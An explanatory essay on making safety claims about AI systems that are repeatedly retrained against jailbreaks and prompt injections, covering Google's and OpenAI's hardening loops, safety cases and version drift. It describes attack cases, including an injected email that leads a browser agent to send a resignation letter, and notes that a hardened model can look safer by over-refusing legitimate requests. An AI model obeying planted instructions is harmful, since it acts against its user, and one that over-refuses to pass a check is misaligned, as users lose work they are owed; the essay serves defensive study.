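# Making safety claims about AI systems that are continuously retrained against attacks

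## How deployed AI systems are retrained against attacks

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, train them to refuse certain requests and add smaller filters to screen their inputs and outputs. People find ways past both safeguards. The developer then changes the product to block the new trick and releases the update, sometimes within days. This process is called hardening, and it has no final step because people keep finding new tricks. Each round may well make the product safer, but it also replaces the version that was tested earlier.

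The system here means everything that determines what a user gets: the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the filters, the hidden instructions the developer places before every conversation, the tools the model can use, such as a browser or a mailbox, and the routing that picks which of several models answers. Hardening can change any of these, and any such change makes a new version, even if the product's name stays the same.

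### Kinds of attack, and how to count them

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two main kinds of attack by who works against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer. For example, a bookshop's chatbot might be instructed never to reveal a novel's ending, and a customer might get the ending anyway by asking it to play a librarian who cannot keep a secret. That jailbreak is harmless, but developers worry about those that aim to extract dangerous knowledge.

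In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by planting an instruction in something the model will read, and the model treats it as an order. For example, a recipe page might contain white text on a white background telling any AI to reply in French, so a reader who wanted an English summary gets a French one. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses a reply in the wrong language as an example. It explains that injections are hard to test for automatically because the attacker's goal can be anything the user did not want, so no single automatic grader covers every case. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) calls hidden injections "indirect" and commands that the attacker types into the prompt "direct". These terms are used loosely, and the same text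 can be both a direct injection and a jailbreak.

A red team is a group of people or automated attackers who try to make a system fail so that someone can measure or fix the failure. It usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, which means little unless readers know what the team counted. For example, if a team makes 50 attempts in each of 20 scenarios and exactly one attempt succeeds in each scenario, the success rate is 2% of attempts but 100% of scenarios.

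It also matters whether the attacker could respond to the defence. A static attack is an old one replayed unchanged, such as last year's librarian request pasted into this year's chatbot. An adaptive attack is developed against the version under test. For example, the customer sees the librarian request fail, tries a crossword clue instead, notices that the chatbot will confirm a correct guess, and works towards the ending from there. Nasr and colleagues want researchers to test defences against adaptive attackers with plenty of computing power, because a defence should be judged by how well it withstands the strongest attacker it could meet.

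### Where the loop comes from

Training a system on the attacks that beat it is older than chatbots. In the early 2010s, researchers showed that small changes to an image could make a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, give the wrong answer. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The natural remedy was adversarial training: generating many such images and training the classifier on them. A computer can find these images with little computation, which helped attackers as well as defenders. Nasr and colleagues recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences.

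Sentences are harder to attack by machine, because a small edit can change what a sentence means. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) therefore had people write the attacks. They took the name and the method from a scheme for writing secure programs. They built a classifier that flags offensive messages, training it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Then they asked crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write messages that the workers found offensive but the classifier would label safe. Workers had two tries for each point, so they could learn from a failed first try. After collecting 1,000 such messages, the team retrained the classifier on everything collected so far and asked the workers to attack it again, for three rounds in all.

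The attacks changed as the team retrained the classifier. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the offensive messages that workers wrote with no classifier to beat, but in only 1.2% of those from the third round, while the share containing the word "not" rose from 2.8% to 9.8%. The team scored its classifiers by F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On fresh attacks from all three rounds, the final classifier scored 67.6, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. On the original Wikipedia test, however, the score fell from 83.3 to 78.0.

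In that study, the classifier trained on two rounds of attacks scored zero on the third. That was inevitable because the third round counted only messages that had fooled that classifier. Iterative hardening generally works this way, with each new round starting from what the current version gets wrong.

### The loop in a modern product

Developers now run this routine on products with many more parts. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes it for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software.

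Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws, and posts on social media and blogs. Staff reproduce each attack to confirm it, discard duplicates, sort the rest by technique and impact, and assign each one an owner. These steps don't require changing the product, but if a threat is urgent, Google can immediately apply what Gavish calls "point fixes", such as blocking text that matches a pattern. Google can also quickly change the rules that clean up links, limit which tools the model may use in sequence, or make the user confirm an action, because these rules are settings in a central policy engine and changing a setting takes less time than retraining a model.

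A pattern that stops one wording of an attack will miss the next, so Google then uses a data generator called Simula to turn each catalogued attack into a family of synthetic variants. Google trains on some of these variants and holds out the rest for validation. Because the held-out variants come from the same catalogue, a good score on them is weak evidence about how the system would handle a new family of attacks.

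Google's engineers then make slower changes. They retrain the classifier safeguards, the smaller models that screen requests and answers, and rewrite the instructions for the filters that are themselves language models. They also train Gemini itself to ignore commands that arrive inside data. To measure the effect of a change, Google runs simulated attacks on Workspace with the defence on and then off.

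A new version can do well on that comparison by refusing more, for example by never opening email. The loop therefore needs a check for lost usefulness. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes the automated attacker of that name, mentions tests of general ability and a set of tasks designed to catch refusals of legitimate requests. If the new version passes, the developer ships it and watches live traffic for attacks that still get through. At this stage, the developer can also act quickly outside the model by banning accounts that attempt attacks.

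Some parts of this process are faster than others. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attack that combined these flaws with a hijack of the agent worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. On June 4, 2026, the security firm Zenity disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run a hidden agent by email, and OpenAI had a fix in place by June 8, as Townsend reported in *SecurityWeek*.

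Testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse took longer. The UK's AI Security Institute began attacking them in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI says the work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. As intended, the safeguards changed from one meeting to the next.

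### The Atlas browser agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, for Mac on 21 October 2025. Paying subscribers could switch on an agent mode in which the model read pages, clicked and typed, so any web page or email it read could carry a prompt injection. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said at the launch that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem", and he listed rapid response to new attack campaigns first among the protections. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, liked the rapid response because a company that can watch all its users for a new attack pattern can block it quickly, though too late for the first victims. He had less faith in the guardrails, writing that "99% is a failing grade" against attackers with time and money.

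Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described the loop. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. During training, it tries attacks, earns a reward when one works, and becomes more likely to use whatever earned the reward. Reinforcement learning suits this job because the harmful tasks, such as a bank transfer, take many steps, and it is clear only at the end whether the attack succeeded.

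Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had encountered the draft while working, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times. OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker gets better feedback than outside attackers do.

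In one attack it found, the attacker puts an email in the user's inbox with an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the instruction as genuine, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. Other attacks took tens or even hundreds of steps, and OpenAI saw strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

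OpenAI then trained updated agents against its best attacker, giving priority to the attacks that still succeeded. This makes sense because an attack the agent already resists teaches it little, but it also skews the training towards whatever this one attacker is good at. OpenAI released the resulting new checkpoint (a saved state of the model's weights) to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards around the model. Records of the attacks can also guide changes to monitoring and to the model's safety instructions.

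OpenAI published no success rate from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agent improved. The release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* list new builds almost weekly between October 2025 and March 2026, but no entry mentions the checkpoint. The entry for 24 February 2026 says that OpenAI made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails. This change makes the agent more useful, but it also exposes the agent to more untrusted text.

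OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the firm Aikido Security, argues that red-teaming catches obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem in place until these systems have clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow. OpenAI concedes much of this in its own wording. The disagreement is over whether an agent that keeps improving is good enough to use in the meantime.

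OpenAI has discontinued Atlas. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about a month's notice that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026, and its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that Atlas no longer receives updates. The agent's functions moved into ChatGPT and into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, describes a new desktop app whose built-in browser can log into accounts and download files, and a second browser on OpenAI's servers where agents work remotely. The Atlas agent could not download files at launch, so the results of OpenAI's tests on Atlas apply to an agent with fewer powers than its replacement.

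OpenAI continued this retraining loop beyond the browser. By July 2026, it had used predecessors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.3, so this kind of hardening now goes into general models that are used in many products.

The retraining loop creates four difficulties for anyone making safety claims about the system. People may no longer be using the version that was tested. Other researchers often cannot reproduce a published attack result, because the version attacked is no longer available or the developer keeps the attacks and settings private. A system trained on one red team's attacks may learn to resist those attacks and little else. Retraining against a new attack can also bring back a weakness that had been fixed in an earlier version.

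## What a safety claim says, and whether it is about a version or a process

In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* described Gemini 2.5 as "our most secure model family to date". The claim may well be true, but it would be hard to disprove because it leaves out most of what a reader would need to test it.

A complete safety claim has six parts: the version of the system, the kind of failure, the attackers and the effort they may use, the measure, the threshold, and the period for which the claim should hold. The table compares Google DeepMind's phrase with a complete claim that uses invented figures for an imaginary email assistant.

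| Part | "Our most secure model family to date" | A complete claim |
|---|---|---|
| System version | A family of several models | The 20 May build of the assistant, with its filters, hidden instructions and tools |
| Kind of failure | Indirect prompt injection, from the context | The assistant sends private data to an outsider because of an instruction hidden in an email |
| Attackers and effort | No information | An automated attacker that gets feedback from this build and makes 1,000 attempts per scenario |
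| Measure | No information | The share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds |
| Threshold | Better than earlier Gemini families | Below 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Period of validity | "To date" | 30 days, or until any part of the system changes |

The invented claim is narrow but checkable. Suppose the developer draws 200 scenarios at random from the situations the claim covers. The developer can make the claim if the attacker succeeds in at most four. Five would be too many, because a system with a true failure rate of 5% would fail five times or fewer about 6% of the time.

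Google DeepMind is more careful further down the same post. It warns that no model is completely immune and that defences tested only against static attacks give a false sense of security.

Anthropic made a more complete safety claim when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company reported that external testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that unlocks almost any forbidden request. The claim covers the attackers, their effort and the kind of failure. It has no threshold, but readers can calculate one. If testers find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate, then finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours, and the users of a popular product can together spend that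 long on it in an afternoon.

The claim also lacks a period of validity, which matters because Anthropic already planned to change the system. Fable 5 routes some risky requests to a weaker model, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had deliberately made this routing cautious at launch. The company expected the system to divert fewer harmless requests as testing continued.

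### Claims about a version and claims about a process

The hypothetical email claim lapses as soon as any part of the system changes. For a product like Atlas, which received new builds almost weekly, it might last a few days. The developer can test every new version and make a fresh claim each time, or it can make a claim about the process that produces the versions. For example, it could claim that whichever version is live, it will fix any attack within 14 days of learning about it. Tests of one version can't support a claim about the process. The developer would need a record of many updates, showing how long the fixes took, how many of them worked and how often an old attack came back.

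Gavish's statement that Google is "continuously improving" its models' resistance to injections is a process claim. But it includes no rate, deadline or measure, so it is about as hard to check as "most secure to date".

Researchers who study adversarial images have worked out what a precise process claim could look like. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that a single model is unlikely to withstand every attack people will invent. In an earlier benchmark, the best defence held up on only 3.3% of images under the worst attack. They want defenders to aim for resilience, which means the defence comes with a way to update the model quickly, and they treat robustness as resilience at one moment.

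Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, use a simpler form of this goal, called continual adaptive robustness. Each type of attack P has a time T(P) at which the defender discovers it. The attacks known at time t form the set K(t) = {P : T(P) ≤ t}, which grows with every discovery. The loss of a model h at time t is then:

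L(h, t) = average over inputs x of [ the largest loss that any attack P in K(t) causes on x ]

If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, this loss is the share of inputs on which at least one known attack works. The measure is strict because it combines the attacks. If one attack works on 3% of inputs and another works on a different 4%, the loss is 7%, rather than the 4% from the stronger attack alone.

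The defender also chooses two tolerances, a small one for known attacks (δ_known) and a larger one for new attacks (δ_unknown), and a grace period Δt. The process achieves continual adaptive robustness if this holds at every time t:

- If the defender discovered any attack less than Δt ago, L(h, t) is at most δ_unknown.
- Otherwise, L(h, t) is at most δ_known.

Here h is whichever model is live at time t, so the definition allows the model to change as often as the defender likes.

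A claim of this form can hold even if the system is in its weaker state much of the time. For example, suppose the grace period is 14 days, the tolerances are 2% and 20%, and one new class of attack is discovered every 30 days. The 20% tolerance then applies for 14 of every 30 days, or about 47% of the time, and the 2% tolerance applies for the other 16. The average failure rate could be as high as 10.4% without breaching the claim. (If discoveries came at random at the same average rate, some grace periods would overlap, and the 20% tolerance would apply about 37% of the time.) If a new class were discovered every 14 days or faster, the 2% tolerance would never apply. To work out the level of risk from the claim, a reader also has to know how often new classes of attack are discovered.

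The 2025 definition counts time from when the defender discovers the attack, so if criminals use an attack secretly for six months, those months are not counted. In 2024, Dai and colleagues counted from when the attacker learns of the attack. That starting point is closer to what users care about, but a developer can hardly measure it. They also required the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, so a chatbot could not meet the tolerance by refusing everything.

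The definition is harder to apply to chatbots than to images. An image attack type is a mathematical set of permitted changes to a picture, but there is no agreed list of classes for text attacks. If someone gets past a chatbot with a variation on an old attack, the developer could count it as a known attack and might then be in breach at once, or count it as a new class and get another 14 days. A usable process claim would have to specify in advance who decides.

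### From version 1 to version 2

A developer that can't repeat every test after every update may want to apply the old results to the new version. The reasoning is that version 1 passed and version 2 is version 1 plus training on more attacks, so version 2 is at least as safe.

"Version 1 passed" describes how that version performed against certain attacks on a certain date. The result supports a broader safety claim only if those attacks resemble the ones people will try and the test covered the whole system, including its filters and tools.

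Updates often bundle several changes, as when OpenAI made the Atlas agent more persistent at tedious jobs, so version 2 of a model may not be just "version 1 plus training on more attacks". The word "plus" is also misleading, because training adjusts the same weights that produced the behaviour in the earlier test rather than adding a separate part to the model.

The conclusion then depends on the unstated premise that training on some attacks never weakens resistance to others. This does not always hold. The offensive-language classifier that Dinan and colleagues retrained on three rounds of attacks lost about five points on its original test, and Dai and colleagues (2025) report that naive retraining on new attacks weakens image classifiers against old ones. Calling version 2 "at least as safe" also assumes that people use it for the same things as version 1 and that the same attackers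 target it.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a better form of the argument in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. In their example, someone infers that a new version of a language model is safe because two earlier versions have run safely for over a year and the new one meets or beats their results on safety benchmarks. Here the new version has at least been tested itself. Lee and colleagues still class this as induction, which depends on how well the tests cover real use and can't guarantee future behaviour.

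Engineers who assess safety-critical software face the same problem. The international standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of safe past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) think there is a reasonable case that this is too strict, since small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do. They think much depends on the kind of change. Suppose engineers add an independent monitor that can only trigger the safe action. The new system then fails only in cases where the old one would have failed too, so its failure rate can't be higher, barring a rare design mistake. If the engineers instead repair known defects, the system probably gets better, but repairs sometimes introduce new faults.

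Retraining a model looks much more like repairing defects than like adding a monitor. So does retraining an existing filter, because the new filter may let through something the old one blocked. Adding a separate filter that can only block answers is most like adding a monitor, but the comparison weakens if blocked requests go to a second model, as they do in Fable 5, because that model has its own failures.

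*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much a little doubt that a new system is as reliable as the old one can raise its expected probability of failure. Let p be the old system's known probability of failing on each use, and c the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. With probability c, the new system's failure probability is at most p. With probability 1 − c, it could be as high as 1, meaning the system always fails. The expected failure probability is therefore at most cp + (1 − c).

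If p is 2% and c is 90%, this limit is 11.8%. If c is 100%, the limit is 2%, so even an assessor who is certain of the improvement can safely claim only the old system's level. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value of c for a bug fix, reasoning that programmers are more likely to improve a program than to damage it. With p still at 2%, the limit is then 51%.

It is implausible that a patched chatbot fails half the time. The figure is so high because the assessor hasn't yet used any test of the new version. Successful tests would bring it down towards 2%, but never below that on these assumptions. In one respect, though, the model understates the risk, because it treats each use as an independent draw, while real attackers repeat whatever worked last time.

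### Frozen versions age too

Developers should still update their models, partly because the loss of a frozen model can never fall. If the model h in the definition above is held fixed, the set of attacks K(t) still grows, and the worst result over a larger set can't be better than the worst result over a smaller one. The claim that the model passed a test in March stays true, but users can infer less and less from it about the current month.

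Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this ageing in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests, dated between February and December 2023, and trained a jailbreak detector on the first month only. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The team then retrained a detector every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels. With false alarms held at 0.1% of ordinary requests, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

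The team assumed that the attackers in this study didn't know about the detector or didn't adapt to it. A frozen defence would probably lose effectiveness faster against people deliberately trying to beat it. But weekly retraining worked because these jailbreaks changed gradually, and the team found that the method fails against completely novel attacks.

 

A developer must therefore choose between a version with good but increasingly outdated evidence and a newer version with less evidence. Updating is often the better choice, but that doesn't make version 1's test results evidence about version 2.

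### Safety cases that change with the system

Some high-hazard industries handle changing systems with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers are supposed to start the case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for advanced AI mostly justify a single decision, the decision to deploy, on the grounds that the developer looked for problems and found none. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step among many.

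*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes safety cases that argue a model lacks a dangerous ability from those that argue safeguards keep people from misusing it. Hardening against attacks matters mainly for the safeguard cases. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safeguard case for an imaginary developer that retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks.

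Their top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a certain large-scale harm above a threshold. To support it, a paid red team measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. A mathematical model then converts that time into risk, using estimates of how many novices would persist for that long. The red team keeps working after release, with access to jailbreaks circulating online. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

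This is a process claim with a grace period, but here the length of the grace period has to depend on how quickly attackers could cause harm. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their illustrative figures, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because a novice's project would be slow even with the assistant's full help. A one-month grace period is therefore short enough. They concede that the argument doesn't work for harms that an attacker could cause within days or with a handful of requests.

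They also require that the safeguards in the test be no stronger, for practical purposes, than those in use. In their example, the test system is patched more often than the live one, after every three successful requests as well as every 24 hours. They justify this by assuming that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. The developer trains on the red team's attacks only through this patching, so that the safeguards aren't just fitted to the team's habits.

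The weakest step for a continuously retrained system is the claim that safeguards will be kept in place "or improved". The evidence is that the developer has committed to this and that an outsider is unlikely to be able to remove the safeguards. Neither addresses the risk that a patch accidentally weakens them. Continued red-teaming might catch such a patch, but only if the team retries attacks that have already stopped working.

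Lee and colleagues address the update directly. Their top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U", and after each update the developer would need four things:

- proof that it followed a formal procedure for changes
- test results with no statistically significant decline from the previous version
- live safety indicators within limits set beforehand
- a record that someone revalidated and approved the safety case

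The test requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a developer could pass it by running small tests. If 4 of 200 attacks succeed against the old version and 9 of 200 against the new one, the success rate has more than doubled, from 2% to 4.5%, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues describe a better rule, a non-inferiority test, in which the developer must show with a stated confidence that any decline is smaller than a fixed margin. Small tests make this rule harder to pass. The developer should also apply the margin to the decline from a fixed baseline, because ten updates that are each one percentage point worse than the previous version add up to a decline of ten points.

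Totals can also hide changes. Two versions might each refuse 50 of 1,000 test requests and still treat 40 of the requests differently. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems, proposes measuring the probability that two consecutive versions choose different kinds of outcome for the same request, such as answering, abstaining or passing it to a person. A high probability isn't necessarily bad, but the comparison shows the developer which requests to inspect. The measure misses changes in the content of an answer, so *RADE* pairs it with tests of correctness. It also calls for both a lasting set of old cases and a fresh set after each update.

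Other proposals concern what happens between updates. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes automatically raising or lowering confidence in a safety claim as data arrive from the running system. When the claim is about attacks, these data are only as good as the developer's ability to notice successful ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that an auditor's assurance expire after a set time or drop automatically when something material changes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which is about models that predict how their surroundings will respond to actions, proposes that the safety case cover who approves a new version and who may order a return to the old one.

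Google and OpenAI already keep attacking their own products after release, and Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. But there appears to be no public example of a developer revising a safety case with each hardening update.

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers praised the case's clear structure but couldn't tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy the model, or whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The only guidance they found on how long the case stays valid was a general assumption in the model card. If a model does not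 reach the alert threshold for a critical capability level, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach that critical level either. The reviewers objected that the company is working to improve some of the abilities the model is claimed to lack. They wanted the case to specify what observations would invalidate it.

That review took six people about one day a week for three months. At that rate, outsiders could never review every build of a product that changes weekly. They could more realistically examine the update process and test a sample of the versions it produces.

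## Version drift: when the system tested is not the system in use

A safety claim covers one version of a system, and people may be using another. In March and April 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model's weights. The changes didn't affect other companies' software that uses the same models through an API, a channel for requests from programs. Whether the programmers still had the system that Anthropic had tested depends on what counts as the same system.

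### What makes two deployments the same

Comparing model names is the easiest way to check whether the system tested is the one in use, but it is also the least reliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, which the provider can point at updated versions. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

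Requiring every part of the system to match is stricter, but outsiders can't inspect most of the parts. Taken literally, the rule would also count the system as new whenever a graphics card was replaced.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare behaviour instead, and treat two APIs as matching if they give the same answers with the same probabilities. Outsiders can test this, but only on a sample of prompts, so two systems could agree on every ordinary request tested and still differ on the one an attacker uses.

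For a safety claim, it makes sense to treat two deployments as the same system if no difference between them can affect the failure that the claim is about. Anyone who reuses an old test result then has to explain why any difference between the tested system and the current one can't affect that failure.

Suppose a developer adds a filter to a simple chatbot without changing its weights, and the filter can only block answers. An earlier upper limit on successful attacks still holds, but an earlier measurement of how many legitimate requests the chatbot refuses does not. Whether the updated chatbot counts as the system that was tested therefore depends on the claim. If the developer instead retrains an existing filter, neither result carries over.

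The effect of a new hidden instruction is harder to judge. One of Anthropic's three changes was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write even less between steps. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm, so Anthropic released it on 16 April. Two models later scored 3% lower on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. An instruction about length looks irrelevant to code quality, so a change's apparent irrelevance is a poor reason to keep relying on an old test result. Some changes to hidden instructions aren't intended. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed a bad update for one and rogue employees for the others.

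Rerouting can change the system for some users and not for others. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure went unnoticed for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, some of which were routed to misconfigured servers. Claude Fable 5 reroutes some requests by design. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against a product's main model and 6% of the time against its backup. Sending 16% of attacks to the backup raises the overall rate to 1.8%, but an attacker who learns what triggers the switch can send every attack to the backup and succeed 6% of the time. A safety claim about the product therefore has to cover the router and both models.

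In the last case, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March because long thinking had made the program look frozen. This setting controls how long the model thinks before answering. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and let users switch back, but most kept the new default until Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. During that month, tests at high effort measured a system that most users weren't running.

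Even the developer may be testing a different build from the one the public uses. Anthropic's remaining change introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff did not catch it. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because an internal experiment and an unrelated display change hid the bug. The company now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build.

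### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Concern about drift goes back to the summer of 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. Each version was given 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked to think step by step and say whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 stopped reasoning step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. It classed almost 99% of the numbers as composite, so it was right about half the time.

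*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the first draft, argues that a change in behaviour doesn't mean a loss of ability. Models acquire their abilities in pre-training, a long and expensive stage that developers don't repeat for an update. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which abilities show up in the answers. The first draft had tested only primes, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime. They concluded that neither version could test for primes, and that the update had switched the model's usual guess from prime to composite.

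The revised study complicates this slightly, because the March version got about 70% of its composites right. But Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, including even numbers, while the critics had removed any number with a factor below 30. The March version could probably identify the easy composites and guessed on the others.

The study's coding test supports the critics more clearly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, apparently because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version scored 70% and the March version 52%.

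The objection is right about ability, but a safety claim is about behaviour. If a model starts to answer requests it used to refuse, it doesn't help that its abilities are unchanged. Developers also harden models largely through fine-tuning, the kind of training that changes behaviour.

### What a dated snapshot fixes

Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions because OpenAI offered both as snapshots, which are versions that a provider keeps available unchanged under a dated name. A business can "pin" its software to a snapshot by requesting that name instead of an alias, a general name that the provider redirects to newer versions. In 2023 OpenAI kept snapshots available for only a few months. Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might matter more than any decline in GPT-4.

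Practice has improved since then. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended dated versions for products and warned that aliases typically switched to a new version within a week of its release. From the 4.6 generation of its models onward, Anthropic treats even undated model names as fixed snapshots. It does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, and it gives each new version a new name.

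Not every dated name has been that stable. In May 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* announced that the name 03-25 now pointed to version 05-06, and presented this as a convenience because developers didn't have to do anything. Later, in the forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that 05-06 had become worse, and a reply confirmed that Google had redirected that name too. An error message would have been less convenient, but it would have shown the customer that the tested version was gone. Once a provider retires a snapshot, outsiders can't repeat the old tests on it.

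Pinning also keeps only the model fixed. A provider can retrain a filter in front of a pinned model or send the request to a faulty server. A product such as Claude Code adds its own instructions and defaults, which can change while the model's name stays the same.

A pinned model misses later hardening. Chen and colleagues also tried a well-known jailbreak on 100 requests that a model should not answer directly. The March version of GPT-4 answered 78% of them and the June version 31%, so a business that stayed on the March snapshot for its better arithmetic also kept a model on which this attack worked far more often. (GPT-3.5 hardly improved, going from 100% to 96%.) This was one attack on a small set of requests, but the trade-off persists. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5.5 as the first Opus model to launch with safeguards in cybersecurity and biology similar to those of Fable 5.1, so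 a business pinned to an older Opus may lack them.

The provider can protect customers who have pinned an old model by updating the filters around it. That is probably the right thing to do, but the system they use is then no longer fixed. A business that wants both current protection and valid test results has to retest.

### How outsiders detect an unannounced change

Gao and colleagues used a statistical test to check whether an API serves the model it names. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are within each batch and across the two batches. If answers resemble their own batch more than the other, by more than chance would explain, the models probably differ. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations they tried. In summer 2024 they applied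 it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave different distributions of answers from the weights Meta had released.

Providers can have ordinary reasons for the difference, such as compressing a model to save money or adjusting it to add features. The test also has trouble detecting subtle substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it on small models whose numbers had been stored less precisely. The test detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which is no better than guessing for a test with a 5% false alarm rate. The same study found that different serving software can make two copies of one model look different.

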